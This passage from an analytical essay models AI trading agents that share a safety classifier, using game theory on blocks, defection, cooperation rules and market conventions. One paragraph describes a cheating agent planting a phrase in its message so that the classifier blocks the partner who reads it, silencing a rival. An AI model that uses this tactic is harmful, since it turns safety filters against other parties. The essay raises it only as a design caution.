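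Private doubt about the classifier can therefore end a swap that would continue if the same risk were publicly known. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who developed the theory further, found that a public signal can restore the multiple equilibria if it is precise enough relative to the private ones. One of these equilibria is "neither delivers", so the result may still be bad. A public notice that the classifier is misbehaving might even lead both firms to choose it.

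Correlation helps here in two ways. It lowers *e*, so at *ρ* = 0.5 private doubt begins to stop swaps at a block rate of about 18% instead of 9%. It also brings blocks closer to being public. Kajii and Morris call an event almost public if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with high probability that it has happened. At *q* = 1% and *ρ* = 0.3, an agent whose order has passed can be 99.3% sure that a willing partner's order has passed too, but a blocked agent can be only about 31% sure that its partner has been blocked. Blocks become almost public only when *ρ* is close to 1, while successful orders are almost public even without correlation.

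The same idea gives the existence threshold for the swap. Kajii and Morris prove that if each agent's action is best whenever the others are at least *p* likely to take theirs, and every unaffected agent is at least *p* sure that the others are unaffected, there is an equilibrium in which all unaffected agents take those actions. Here *p* is 5/11 and an unblocked agent is 1 − *e* sure that the others are unblocked, so the swap exists if 1 − *e* ≥ 5/11, which gives *e* ≤ 6/11 as before.

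They also show that very little private doubt can destroy a riskier arrangement. In their version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, two players gain 1 each if both cooperate, and one that cooperates alone loses 2. The players exchange automatic confirmations, and each message has a small chance of being lost. One player refuses to cooperate if it has received exactly *k* messages. When *k* is large, this hardly ever happens, yet in equilibrium nobody cooperates, however many confirmations have arrived. A player that has received nearly *k* messages won't cooperate because it fears the other will refuse, one that has received slightly fewer won't cooperate because it fears the other has that worry, and the same reasoning extends to every number of messages.

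A player in that game needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the partner will cooperate before cooperating too. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium between two players survives all vanishing doubts of this kind if the confidence levels the players need add up to no more than 1. Without blocks, the solvent swap meets this condition, since each firm needs to be 5/11 sure that the other will try, and the total is 10/11. With independent blocks at 10%, each firm needs to be 50.5% sure, so the total is just over 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. At the same block rate and *ρ* = 0.5, each firm needs to be only 47.8% sure, so the guarantee applies.

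## Can agents that deal repeatedly tell a block from a defection?

Agents that share a classifier can often tell a block from a defection. An agent that was just blocked has good reason to think its partner was blocked too, while an agent whose order went through has more reason to suspect a defection. Some common strategies for repeated dealings ignore this evidence, so a single block can end a good relationship.

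Suppose the paint maker and the cleaning firm swap drums every working day. As in an earlier version of the swap, a load costs 2.5 to send and is worth 6.5 to receive, so a full swap earns each firm 4. On any single day, each firm does better by keeping its drums, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and keeping the drums on purpose is a defection. Repetition can make sending the drums worthwhile, because a firm that keeps them today may receive nothing tomorrow.

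Correlation doesn't affect the expected payoff of a single attempted swap in this version, so any effect must come from how the agents react afterwards. The block rate is 2%, with a fresh draw each day, and each agent reacts only to which drums moved.

### Two tit-for-tat agents

Tit-for-tat delivers on the first day and then copies what the other agent did the day before. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, 2007).

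If the classifier always blocks both agents together, the first block ends the swaps for good. Neither firm receives anything that day, so both withhold their drums the next day, and each keeps copying the other's refusal. Blocks only stop deliveries, so nothing restarts the swaps. At a block rate of 2%, the first block comes after 50 days on average.

Independent blocks also lead to lasting mutual defection, but more slowly, after about 75 days on average. Suppose the classifier blocks only the paint maker on Monday. On Tuesday the cleaning firm retaliates, but the paint maker, which received its drums on Monday, delivers. On Wednesday they swap roles. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this alternation as a standard weakness of tit-for-tat. It continues until the classifier blocks the day's only delivery, after which neither firm delivers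 again.

The extra 25 days do not raise either firm's average earnings. Two tit-for-tat agents run two chains of deliveries, each alternating daily between the firms. One chain starts with the paint maker and the other with the cleaning firm. The first block in a chain ends it, after an average of 49 deliveries. Correlated blocks end both chains on the same day, while independent blocks usually end one before the other. The 75-day figure is the average life of the longer chain. In both cases, each firm makes 49 deliveries on average and earns 196 in total. In the original exchange game, where one-sided deliveries destroy value, the same behaviour would earn each firm 196 with correlated blocks and about 60 with independent ones.

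The usual models predict less harm because their errors can cause cooperation as well as prevent it, whereas a block can only prevent it. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), for example, assumes that each player independently makes occasional mistakes, which include cooperating by accident. An accidental delivery would restart the exchange after it had stopped, so two tit-for-tat agents would deliver about half the time in the long run. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Correlated Noisy Payoffs* (Evans and Sesmero, 2021) cites a related argument that execution errors do less harm than misread signals because they make even a determined cheater cooperate now and then.

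More patience helps if blocks don't persist. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. If blocks always hit both agents and occurred independently on 2% of days, two agents using this strategy would keep swapping for 2,550 days on average. But a classifier usually repeats its verdict on the same text. If each block had an even chance of recurring the next day, with the same overall rate, the swaps would last only about 200 days.

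### Two win-stay, lose-shift agents

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if that action was rewarded and switches if it wasn't. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) found it unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations.

After a joint block, neither firm has delivered or received anything, so both switch to delivering and the swap resumes the next day. With fully correlated blocks, the firms complete the swap on 98% of days, losing only the days when the classifier blocks them.

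A one-sided block costs an extra day. If the classifier blocks only the paint maker on Monday, the paint maker has received drums without sending any, so it "wins" and repeats its inaction. The cleaning firm has lost, so it stops delivering. On Tuesday neither delivers, both lose, and both switch back on Wednesday. One-sided blocks follow 3.92% of attempted swaps when blocks are independent, so the share of days with a completed swap is

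0.98² / (1 + 0.0392) ≈ 92.4%.

| Block rate 2% | Independent | *ρ* = 0.8 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat: average days until lasting defection | 75 | 58 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: days with a completed swap | 92.4% | 96.8% | 98% |

A firm that never delivers can exploit this strategy nearly every second day, gaining an average of about 3.2 a day while the honest firm loses about 1.2. The strategy also depends on the two firms moving at the same time. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift corrects errors when players take turns, so firms that ship on alternate days need a different strategy.

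### An agent's own block as evidence

An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift forgives joint blocks even if it doesn't understand the classifier. An agent that understands the classifier can estimate how likely it is that a missing delivery was caused by a block rather than a defection.

Suppose the classifier screens each agent's input before the agent decides what to do. An agent whose input passes then chooses to defect 2% of the time. Let *q* = 2% and *ρ* = 0.8. If the classifier blocked me, it also blocked my partner with probability *q* + *ρ*(1 − *q*) = 0.804. My partner can also fail to deliver because its input passed and it chose to defect, which has probability 0.196 × 0.02 ≈ 0.004. The chance that its inaction was a block is therefore

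0.804 / (0.804 + 0.004) ≈ 99.5%.

If my order went through, the probability that the classifier blocked my partner is only the one-sided block risk, *e* = 0.004. The probability of a deliberate defection is then 0.996 × 0.02 ≈ 0.020, and the same calculation gives

0.004 / (0.004 + 0.020) ≈ 17%.

With independent blocks, my own status reveals nothing, and the answer is about 50% either way. (If the classifier screens only finished orders, a defector has submitted nothing to block. The figures for *ρ* = 0.8 are then 97.5% and 16%.)

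These percentages depend heavily on how honest the partner is. If it defects only once in a thousand opportunities, there is about an 80% chance that its inaction was a block, even when my order went through. In an equilibrium where nobody cheats, every missing delivery is a block. The agents still have to punish some missing deliveries, because otherwise nothing would deter cheating.

When an agent decides which failures to punish, the likelihoods matter more than the partner's character. If the agent's own order has gone through, an honest partner fails to deliver only 0.4% of the time, while a cheat always fails, so a failure is 250 times as likely with a cheat. If the classifier has blocked the agent's order, an honest partner fails 80.4% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.24. Punishing failures in this second case hardly deters anyone and destroys a lot of honest trade. With independent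 blocks, the ratio is 50 in both cases, so there is no reason to treat them differently.

### The excuse rule, and whether a cheat can use it

An agent can therefore excuse its partner for not delivering whenever the classifier blocked the agent itself. Under tit-for-tat with this rule, an agent that was blocked yesterday delivers today, whatever its partner did. Otherwise, it copies what its partner did yesterday.

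With fully correlated blocks, that is enough, and the firms complete the swap on 98% of days. At *ρ* = 0.8 it isn't, because the classifier blocks exactly one of the two agents about once in 128 days. The other agent's order went through, so it has no reason to excuse the blocked agent and retaliates. The blocked agent then retaliates in turn, and the two alternate as before. They resume cooperating only when the classifier next blocks both at once, which takes about 62 days on average. They would spend about a third of their time in this alternating retaliation.

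When a one-sided block stops an agent from delivering, the agent can fix the problem by letting its partner skip one delivery without retaliating. Game theorists call a similar strategy contrite tit-for-tat. The skipped delivery also leaves the firms even, since each has now delivered alone once. With this rule, the firms complete the swap on about 97% of days at *ρ* = 0.8, which is as good as win-stay, lose-shift.

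It is much harder to exploit, though. A firm that never delivers receives drums on the first day and afterwards only when the classifier blocked its victim the day before, which averages about 0.13 a day. A firm that alternated between defecting one day and accepting the retaliation the next would earn about 2 a day, compared with about 3.9 for an honest firm.

A cheat also can't time its defections to be excused. If its own order would have passed, there is only a 0.4% chance that the classifier blocked its partner's. An excused defection never brings the cheat free drums, because the partner can excuse it only after the partner's own order was blocked. The cheat saves at most the 2.5 it would have spent on sending a load that day.

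More worryingly, a cheating agent could create the excuse itself by putting a phrase in its message that triggers the classifier when its partner reads it. This is pointless in the solvent swap, because a blocked partner sends nothing. But in an auction, an agent's whole aim may be to silence a rival, and a rival that follows the excuse rule would forgive it every time. The rule is therefore safe in the swap, but not necessarily in games where an agent gains from its partner's silence.

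### Filtering out a shared shock

Economists have studied the same difficulty in cartels. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms see the market price but not how much their competitors sell, so a low price may mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms respond to low prices with a temporary price war. In equilibrium nobody has cheated, but ignoring low prices would encourage firms to cheat. Agents that share a classifier have one advantage over these firms, because an agent that is blocked has a clue that the classifier may have blocked the others too.

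Firms may be able to cooperate even without that clue. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin later proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes with noisy public signals, provided the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's. Warehouse records meet this condition because they show whose drums failed to leave. Very patient firms therefore don't need correlation to cooperate. It mainly affects how much honest trade they lose to mistaken punishments.

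The idea of using one's own result to interpret someone else's goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on incentives. He showed that when a common shock affects workers' results, an employer should compare the workers with one another to filter out the shock. If their luck is independent, the comparison adds nothing. The excuse rule applies the same idea to two agents. If many agents traded the same goods, an agent could compare its partner's result with all of theirs, which would be more reliable than using only its own.

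People seem to make this comparison when they can. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied 136 students who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, both players saw a signal about each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In the other, the signals were independent.

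With correlated signals, players who had just cooperated kept cooperating 71% of the time when both signals were bad, but 33% of the time when only their partner's was. With independent signals, the figures were 86% and 79%. More than half of the players in the correlated version used strategies based on whether the signals matched.

Yet correlation did not increase cooperation overall. Cooperation averaged 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones, although in theory only the correlated version could support cooperation. Many players with correlated signals responded to a mismatch by defecting for the rest of the game. Players with independent signals couldn't be sure that anyone had cheated, and about three-quarters of them kept cooperating.

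Such severe punishment would be harmful with a real classifier, because real blocks are unlikely to be perfectly correlated. Two agents that stop trading permanently after a mismatch would never stop by mistake at *ρ* = 1, but they would last only about 128 days on average at *ρ* = 0.8, and about 26 with independent blocks. A mismatch proves cheating only in the laboratory version, so agents should respond to it with a limited punishment.

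Experiments with random payoffs are consistent with this. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noise reduces cooperation because players draw wrong conclusions about each other. Their 2021 experiment, with 178 participants, tested whether correlation between the two players' payoff shocks would help. Each player knew her own payoff and whether her partner's was above a level she had chosen. Stronger correlation tended to reduce mistaken inferences, but positive correlation had no clear effect on average cooperation, and negative correlation lowered it.

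The average combines two opposite effects. Correlation increased cooperation between players who had both started by cooperating, and reduced it between players who had both started by defecting. Evans and Sesmero also ran simulations in which successful strategies survived and poor ones disappeared, and correlation did raise cooperation in those. Clearer evidence helps players recognize both defection and cooperation, so its effect depends on who is playing. None of these experiments involved language models or blocked actions, and software agents might use such evidence more consistently than students do.

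### Models with a separate probability for joint errors

Most repeated-game models assume independent errors, but a few give joint errors their own probability. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) use *ε* for the probability that only one particular player misreads the other's action, and *r* for the probability that both do. When two agents both intend to deliver, *ε* can stand for the chance that the classifier blocks only one particular agent, and *r* for the chance that it blocks both. At *q* = 2% and *ρ* = 0.8, *ε* is about 0.4% and *r* about 1.6%. Hao and colleagues normally expect joint errors to be rarer than one-sided ones, but with a shared classifier at the same *q*, joint errors become more likely once *ρ* exceeds about 0.49.

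A zero-determinant strategy lets one player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. One type, called an equalizer, fixes the other player's average payoff at a chosen level. An agent using an equalizer would not need to know why a delivery failed, because cheating could not raise its partner's long-run average. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) proves that, when players can misread each other's moves, the only strategies that enforce such a relationship are zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones, such as always cooperating.

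Correlation does not matter for these strategies, because the equations that determine whether they exist contain only the sum *ε* + *r*, which is each player's own error rate and equals *q* at every correlation. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) adds a chance that the game ends after each round. With no errors, an equalizer can exist in its numerical example only if the game continues with a probability of at least 33.3%. The paper's formula gives a minimum of 34.7% at an error rate of 2%, whether the errors are independent or always shared.

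For most other strategies, *ε* and *r* affect the path of play separately, as they did for win-stay, lose-shift. The models also describe misread signals, which can make a defection look like cooperation, so their exact thresholds don't apply to blocks.

### What an agent may not know

The excuse rule relies on the two agents sharing a classifier, and they may not know whether they do. Wrongly assuming that they do does little harm. If their blocks are independent, an agent that follows the rule still excuses its partner only after its own block, on about 2% of days, and the version with the skipped delivery does about as well as win-stay, lose-shift. The agents can also find some evidence in their shared history. Over 1,000 days of honest dealing, both deliveries should fail on about 16 days if *ρ* = 0.8, and on less than one if blocks are independent.

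Blocks do more damage if an agent can't see its own. A refusal can reach the agent's software as a normal response, so the agent may believe it delivered. After a joint block, each firm thinks it kept its word and the other cheated. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents would then both stop delivering for a day before recovering. The share of completed swaps would fall from 98% to 96% with fully correlated blocks, and from 92.4% to about 89% with independent blocks. The excuse rule can't operate at all. An agent can avoid this by checking with its own warehouse before blaming its partner.

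When a provider suspends one side's account, the other side can't tell that the account was suspended. If the provider suspends the paint maker for a week, the cleaning firm sees seven days of apparent defection while its own orders go through, and it would wrongly treat its partner as a cheat.

The paint maker can explain that it was blocked, but a cheat can make the same claim, and a firm that accepted every such claim could keep sending drums without receiving any. A notice from the provider that the partner could verify would remove this problem. Without one, a claim is still somewhat informative if each agent states its own status before hearing the other's. At *q* = 2% and *ρ* = 0.8, the other agent's report confirms an honest claim 80.4% of the time, but a false claim only 2% of the time if the liar picks its days without knowing whether its partner was blocked. A claim is therefore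 about 40 times as likely to be confirmed if it is honest, and five times as likely to go unconfirmed if it is false.

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna developed a similar idea for firms whose private sales figures are more closely correlated when they charge similar prices. Bao and colleagues explain that the firms can share their figures and infer from a mismatch that one of them cut prices. For agents that share a classifier, a single unconfirmed claim of being blocked is weak evidence of defection, but a partner that regularly reports blocks when other agents report none is worth investigating. It may be lying, or it may trade in goods that the classifier blocks more often.

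Reputation systems can spread a wrong inference beyond the pair. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, model a population in which everyone shares the same opinion of each member, so one mistaken assessment misleads everybody. A marketplace that records a block as a broken promise would similarly mislead the paint maker's other customers. But the marketplace can also see whether other solvent traders failed to deliver at the same moment, so it is better placed than either firm to excuse the failure.

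### Five blocks as evidence of danger

Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion about the blocked content. Suppose five purchasing agents read the same supplier's data sheet and the classifier blocks all five. A sixth agent, or a human reviewer, might take this as five separate warnings about the supplier.

Suppose 1% of such sheets are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 90% of dangerous sheets and 2% of harmless ones. One block raises the probability of danger to about 31%. Five independent blocks would make danger almost certain. But if the same classifier blocks the same text five times, the probability stays at about 31%, because the last four blocks add no information.

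*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls a report of this kind an epistemic Sybil, meaning one that adds no information to the reports already received. Bara had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. A nominal 95% interval contained the true value 94% of the time with a single estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. The problem disappeared when each estimate came from a different source.

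Blocks on different texts fall somewhere in between. In a simple statistical model with normally distributed errors, Bara shows that *m* equally correlated reports are worth

*m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At *ρ* = 0.8, five reports are worth about 1.2. That is only a rough guide for blocks, which are yes-or-no verdicts, and the correlation between wrongful blocks would have to be measured separately.

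Bara also proves that an agent can't tell from the reports alone how strong the evidence is. If two sources are each right 70% of the time and agree, the probability that they are right is 70% if one copied the other and about 84% if they worked independently, but the reports look identical in both cases. The sixth agent therefore needs to know which classifier produced the blocks and what text it classified. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated high-risk requests should make the same check, because otherwise one harmless data sheet, read by five of a firm's agents, could count as five offences.

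## Can one shared block push a whole population into a worse convention?

It can, if the agents judge one another by which orders went out and can't see which ones the classifier stopped. Just as the five blocked data sheets could mislead one observer about a supplier, a shared block can mislead a whole marketplace of agents about each other's intentions. For example, if the classifier stops everybody for one day, each agent can conclude that the others have lost interest, and nobody delivers from then on, even though the classifier works again.

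Economists call a pattern of play a convention if a population keeps following it because everyone expects it. The exchange game has two conventions, "everyone delivers" and "nobody delivers".

### How rare mistakes select a convention

Suppose 20 firms trade solvents in one marketplace. Each round, the marketplace pairs them at random to play the exchange game and then publishes how many delivered. The agents know nothing about the classifier. An agent delivers in the next round if more than 5/11 of the firms delivered in the last one, which means at least ten of the 20.

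Without mistakes, a convention would last forever. Now let each agent occasionally take the wrong action, independently of the others. Upsetting "everyone delivers" takes 11 mistakes in the same round, and upsetting "nobody delivers" takes 10. If each agent errs with a small probability *ε*, the chances per round are approximately

- 167,960*ε*¹¹ of leaving "everyone delivers", and
- 184,756*ε*¹⁰ of leaving "nobody delivers".

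The large numbers are the numbers of ways to choose 11 or 10 agents out of 20. Dividing the first chance by the second gives about 0.9*ε*, so at a mistake rate of 1% the population would spend less than 1% of its time in the worse convention. That share shrinks to zero as *ε* does.

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed populations of this kind, in which agents never stop making mistakes. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result for agents that see only part of the past record. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mistake rate goes to zero. Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski (2018), in *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, credit the concept to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, and note that the risk-dominant convention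 is the stable one in the model of Mailath and colleagues. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the same result for learning algorithms that adapt separately and with noise. This result favours the firms in the solvent market, where the risk-dominant convention also pays best.

This is only slightly good news, because the difference between 11 and 10 mistakes is small. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that the agents' attitude to risk can change which convention is stable. For example, a risk-averse agent might value an even chance of 4 or −2.5 at 0.23, instead of the average of 0.75. By the paper's formula, that agent delivers only if about 55% of the others do. Upsetting "everyone delivers" then takes 10 mistakes and restoring it takes 11, so "nobody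 delivers" becomes the stable convention.

The theory also has a practical weakness. At a mistake rate of 1%, 11 independent mistakes coincide about once in 10¹⁷ rounds, so the population would stay in its starting convention for longer than any market will exist. Correlated mistakes can coincide far more often, so the population loses that protection.

### Eleven blocks at once

The exponents 11 and 10 come from multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes, which is valid only if the mistakes are independent. In the mixture model, a single shared draw blocks all 20 agents with probability *ρq*, and it counts as one event no matter how many agents it blocks.

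If all 20 agents start out trying to deliver and the block rate is 10%, independent blocks stop at least 11 of them in about 7 rounds out of 10 million. At *ρ* = 0.5, the shared draw alone stops at least 11 in 5% of rounds. The beta-binomial model, in which a shared shock can be partial, gives similar results.

| Block correlation *ρ* | Mixture: chance of tipping per round | Mixture: average rounds until it tips | Beta-binomial: chance of tipping per round | Beta-binomial: average rounds until it tips |
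|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007% | 1.4 million | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 | 0.6% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20 | 7% | 13 |

These calculations describe an invented market and assume that a shared shock reaches all 20 firms. That is plausible if all of them trade solvents and the classifier is retrained, but not if only one does and the rest sell something unrelated, such as flowers.

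A low block rate offers less protection here than in a single encounter, where the correlation hardly mattered once blocks became rare. With *q* = 0.1% and *ρ* = 0.5, the mixture still tips the market after 2,000 rounds on average, or about eight years of working days, whereas independent blocks at that rate would practically never tip it. Adding firms doesn't help either, because a shared block is just as likely in a larger market. Independent blocks would have to stop at least 110 agents in one round to tip a market of 200.

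### The way back

Once the market has tipped into "nobody delivers", the classifier can't tip it back, because blocks only stop deliveries. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) interprets the shocks in Young's model as slips in carrying out a strategy, which also describes a block, but points out that every combination of actions must be able to occur by mistake. Blocks don't meet that condition, so if they are the only noise, "nobody delivers" is permanent at every correlation, including zero. The correlation only determines how soon the market gets there.

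Suppose agents in the bad convention experiment, each independently trying a delivery in 5% of rounds. The market recovers if at least ten deliveries go out in the same round. At *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.5, recovery happens about once in 140 million rounds, whereas collapse happens about once in 20.

Firms that agree to restart together do much better. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the standard theory can give unrealistic results where players are able to act in groups, as they can in the solvent market. If exactly ten firms agree to deliver on the same day, all ten orders have to pass the classifier. At a block rate of 10%, the chance of this is 35% with independent blocks, 62% at *ρ* = 0.5 and 90% if the classifier always blocks all or none. The correlation that caused the collapse therefore makes a restart easier when every order has to pass. With twelve firms, two orders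 can fail, so the chance of a restart is 89% even with independent blocks.

How a population returns to the better convention also depends on how its agents learn. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, which Kamiński and colleagues extend to three-player games, agents drift towards whichever action earned more on average, rather than calculating a best reply to the last round. In the extended model's stag hunt, three hunters share a stag worth 6, while a hare is worth 1 to whoever catches it. If only three hunters exist, one mistake ends the stag hunting and it takes three mistakes to restore it. In a large population, stag hunting is the stable convention, because three hunters who choose stag by mistake and land in the same party earn 2 each, more than everyone else, and others start to copy them.

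If every agent copied the more profitable action, the solvent traders' market would recover after about 50 rounds on average, again with 5% experimentation and *ρ* = 0.5. It would recover because two experimenters who meet earn 4 each, while the firms that kept their drums earn almost nothing. The market would still collapse again 20 rounds or so after each recovery, so it would deliver a bit under a third of the time. The claim that a market never recovers therefore holds for agents that respond to the last round's count, but not for every learning rule.

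### Two opposite predictions

In a single encounter at a block rate of 10%, raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.5 made wary agents deliver. In the solvent market, the same change cuts the duration of the good convention from 1.4 million rounds to 20. The table compares the average total payoff per firm over 1,000 rounds.

| *q* = 10% | Independent blocks | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agents that follow risk dominance | 0 | 3,350 |
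| Naive adapters that start by delivering | 3,105 | 67 |

Both predictions follow from the same payoffs and the same classifier, but they differ in which rounds an agent learns from. An informed agent considers only what its partner does when its own order goes out, and at *ρ* = 0.5 a willing partner's drums then arrive 95% of the time. A naive adapter looks at the whole market's last round, even if the classifier blocked its own order too. It stops delivering because of that round, although the round contains no information about the danger of delivering alone, since the agent delivered nothing.

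It is still unclear whether real purchasing agents behave like the informed agent or the naive adapter. An agent could reason like the informed one if its instructions explain the classifier. But one that reads a supplier's recent delivery rate from a dashboard is a naive adapter, however capable its language model, because that rate doesn't separate blocks from refusals.

### Memory, timing and notices

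A longer memory helps against short shocks. If each agent averages the last five rounds instead of using only the last, one or two blocked rounds leave the average above 5/11 in nearly all cases. The market then tips only if the classifier blocks everyone in three rounds out of five. In the mixture at *ρ* = 0.5, that takes about 1,600 rounds on average instead of 20.

The improvement depends on blocks being drawn afresh each round. Real blocks can persist, and a market with a five-round memory collapses after a three-round outage. As a rough rule, a population can survive a complete outage about half as long as its memory. Memory also delays recovery, since a coordinated restart has to continue for three rounds before the average justifies it.

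Staggered decisions have a similar effect. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, one randomly chosen agent revises its action at a time. If the solvent traders did this, only one of them would stop after a single blocked round. In the next round 19 would still try to deliver, and traders who revised later would see a healthy market. A complete outage would have to last about 15 rounds, on average, for 11 different traders to stop.

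Neither change stops the agents from mistaking a block for a choice, which is the underlying error. The simplest correction uses the same idea as the excuse rule for pairs. An agent ignores any round in which the classifier blocked it. If the classifier blocks all 20 agents, all 20 ignore the round and carry on. If it blocks 15, those 15 carry on and the other five stop. In the next round about 13 or 14 orders get through, which is enough to bring the five back. The correction is weaker when the classifier blocks only 11 or 12, because a few more blocks in the next round can still push the number of orders that get through below ten.

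Notices that mark blocked orders in the public record would work better, if the agents count each marked order as an attempt to deliver. At *ρ* = 0.5, marking ten of the 20 orders is enough to keep the market going after a complete block. If agents instead delete marked orders and calculate the share from the rest, a complete block with just one order left unmarked produces a record of no deliveries and one apparent refusal.

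A notice that arrives before the next round prevents the collapse. If it arrives a week later, the latest records show real refusals by agents that reacted to the block, so correcting the old entry no longer changes what an agent with a short memory sees. The firms would then also need to agree on a restart.

### Shocks that reach everyone

Some evolutionary models already let the mistake rate vary for the whole population at once. The closest match to a shared block is *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Time-Varying Mutation Rates in Coordination Games*, which extends the model of Mailath and colleagues by letting the mistake rate change over time. When the changes are separate for each agent, they don't affect how the population divides its time between the equilibria. When they are common to everyone, they bias the population against the risk-dominant equilibrium. The paper derives a condition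 under which this bias is strong enough that no equilibrium is certain to prevail in the long run.

A small calculation for the solvent market suggests why. Assume for now that mistakes go in both directions and average 1%, but come in bursts. In one round out of ten, every agent has a 10% chance of erring, and in the other nine nobody errs. During a burst, 10 simultaneous mistakes are about 10¹⁰ times as likely as at a steady 1%, and 11 are about 10¹¹ times as likely. Bursts therefore increase the chance of an upset more for the convention that takes more mistakes to upset, and the share of time in "nobody delivers" rises from about 0.9% at the steady rate to 9%. With rarer but stronger bursts, a 50% mistake rate in one round out of 50, the share rises to 41%.

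Shared noise doesn't always work against the risk-dominant equilibrium, however. *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks* (Fudenberg and Harris, 1992) models a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, and random shocks affect everyone's payoffs at the same time. In one class of games, the population still ends up concentrated at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The shocks in this model change the payoffs of actions, whereas a block changes which action happens, and that difference seems to matter as much as whether agents share the noise.

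In these models, mistakes or shocks can also help a population leave a bad convention, but a block cannot. A shared classifier should therefore create a stronger bias against delivering than *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Time-Varying Mutation Rates* implies, though no published model seems to combine common shocks with errors that only stop actions.

### Learners with common or private luck

Simulations with learning programs show that shared shocks can help a pair return to cooperation. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studied pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value, based on its own payoffs. It nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. The players kept no record of each other's moves, so they could judge a partner only by their own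 payoffs.

Each player received either 5 or nothing in each round. The chance of receiving 5 was 20% if neither player cooperated, 50% if one did and 90% if both did, and cooperating cost 2.5. On average, players earned 2 each when both cooperated and 1 each when both defected, while a lone defector earned 2.5 and its partner 0. One version used a single draw to decide both players' payments, and the other used a separate draw for each player. Compte ran each setting for 200,000 rounds, and the table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

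| Rate of experimentation | Common luck | Private luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 10% | 23% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 25% | 6% | 6% |

At the lowest rate of experimentation, the average payoff was 1.51 with common luck and 1.08 with private luck, which is hardly better than permanent defection.

Cooperation, once established, lasted about equally long with private and common luck. Private luck mainly prolonged the periods of defection. When both players are defecting and share a run of bad luck, both lower their estimate of what defection earns at the same time, so they may switch to cooperating together. With private luck, one player usually switches while the other still favours defection. The player that switched then earns less and switches back. The first player to favour cooperation still did so sooner with private luck, after a median of 17 rounds compared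 with 23 with common luck, when play started from defection with 10% experimentation.

Frequent experimentation removed the advantage of common luck because the players' separate experiments made their estimates diverge. A small bias towards cooperation also removed it. When both players added a bonus of 0.06 to their estimate of cooperation, average payoffs rose from 1.27 to 1.77 with common luck and from 1.12 to 1.78 with private luck. Neither player could have earned more with any other bonus Compte tested.

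These shocks changed payoffs but never stopped a player's chosen action, so the results can only partly predict the effects of a classifier. Shared bad luck can make defection look unattractive, but a shared block has no effect when nobody attempts a delivery, so it offers no similar way out of "nobody delivers". The lesson about timing still applies. Agents return to cooperation more easily when something makes them reconsider at the same time, such as a run of bad luck or an agreed restart date.

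### When the agents also share what they learn

So far each agent has learned separately. When many agents learn through a single model instead, noise in every agent's experience affects the estimates they all share. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One neural network chose every agent's actions and learned from all their results.

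Weng and Lee varied exploration, meaning how randomly the network chose actions during training. More exploration led to less cooperation, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. They measured cooperation after training, with learning switched off and randomness at the same low level in every case, so the drop in cooperation persisted after the extra randomness was gone. Blocks could have a comparable effect if a provider or a large customer trains one model on many agents' records and those records list blocked deliveries as ordinary failures.

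The comparison is limited because the 900 agents shared the *amount* of randomness but not the random draws. In the terms used for blocks, they had a common *q* and no built-in *ρ*. The experiment provides evidence about shared learning under noise but doesn't test simultaneous errors.

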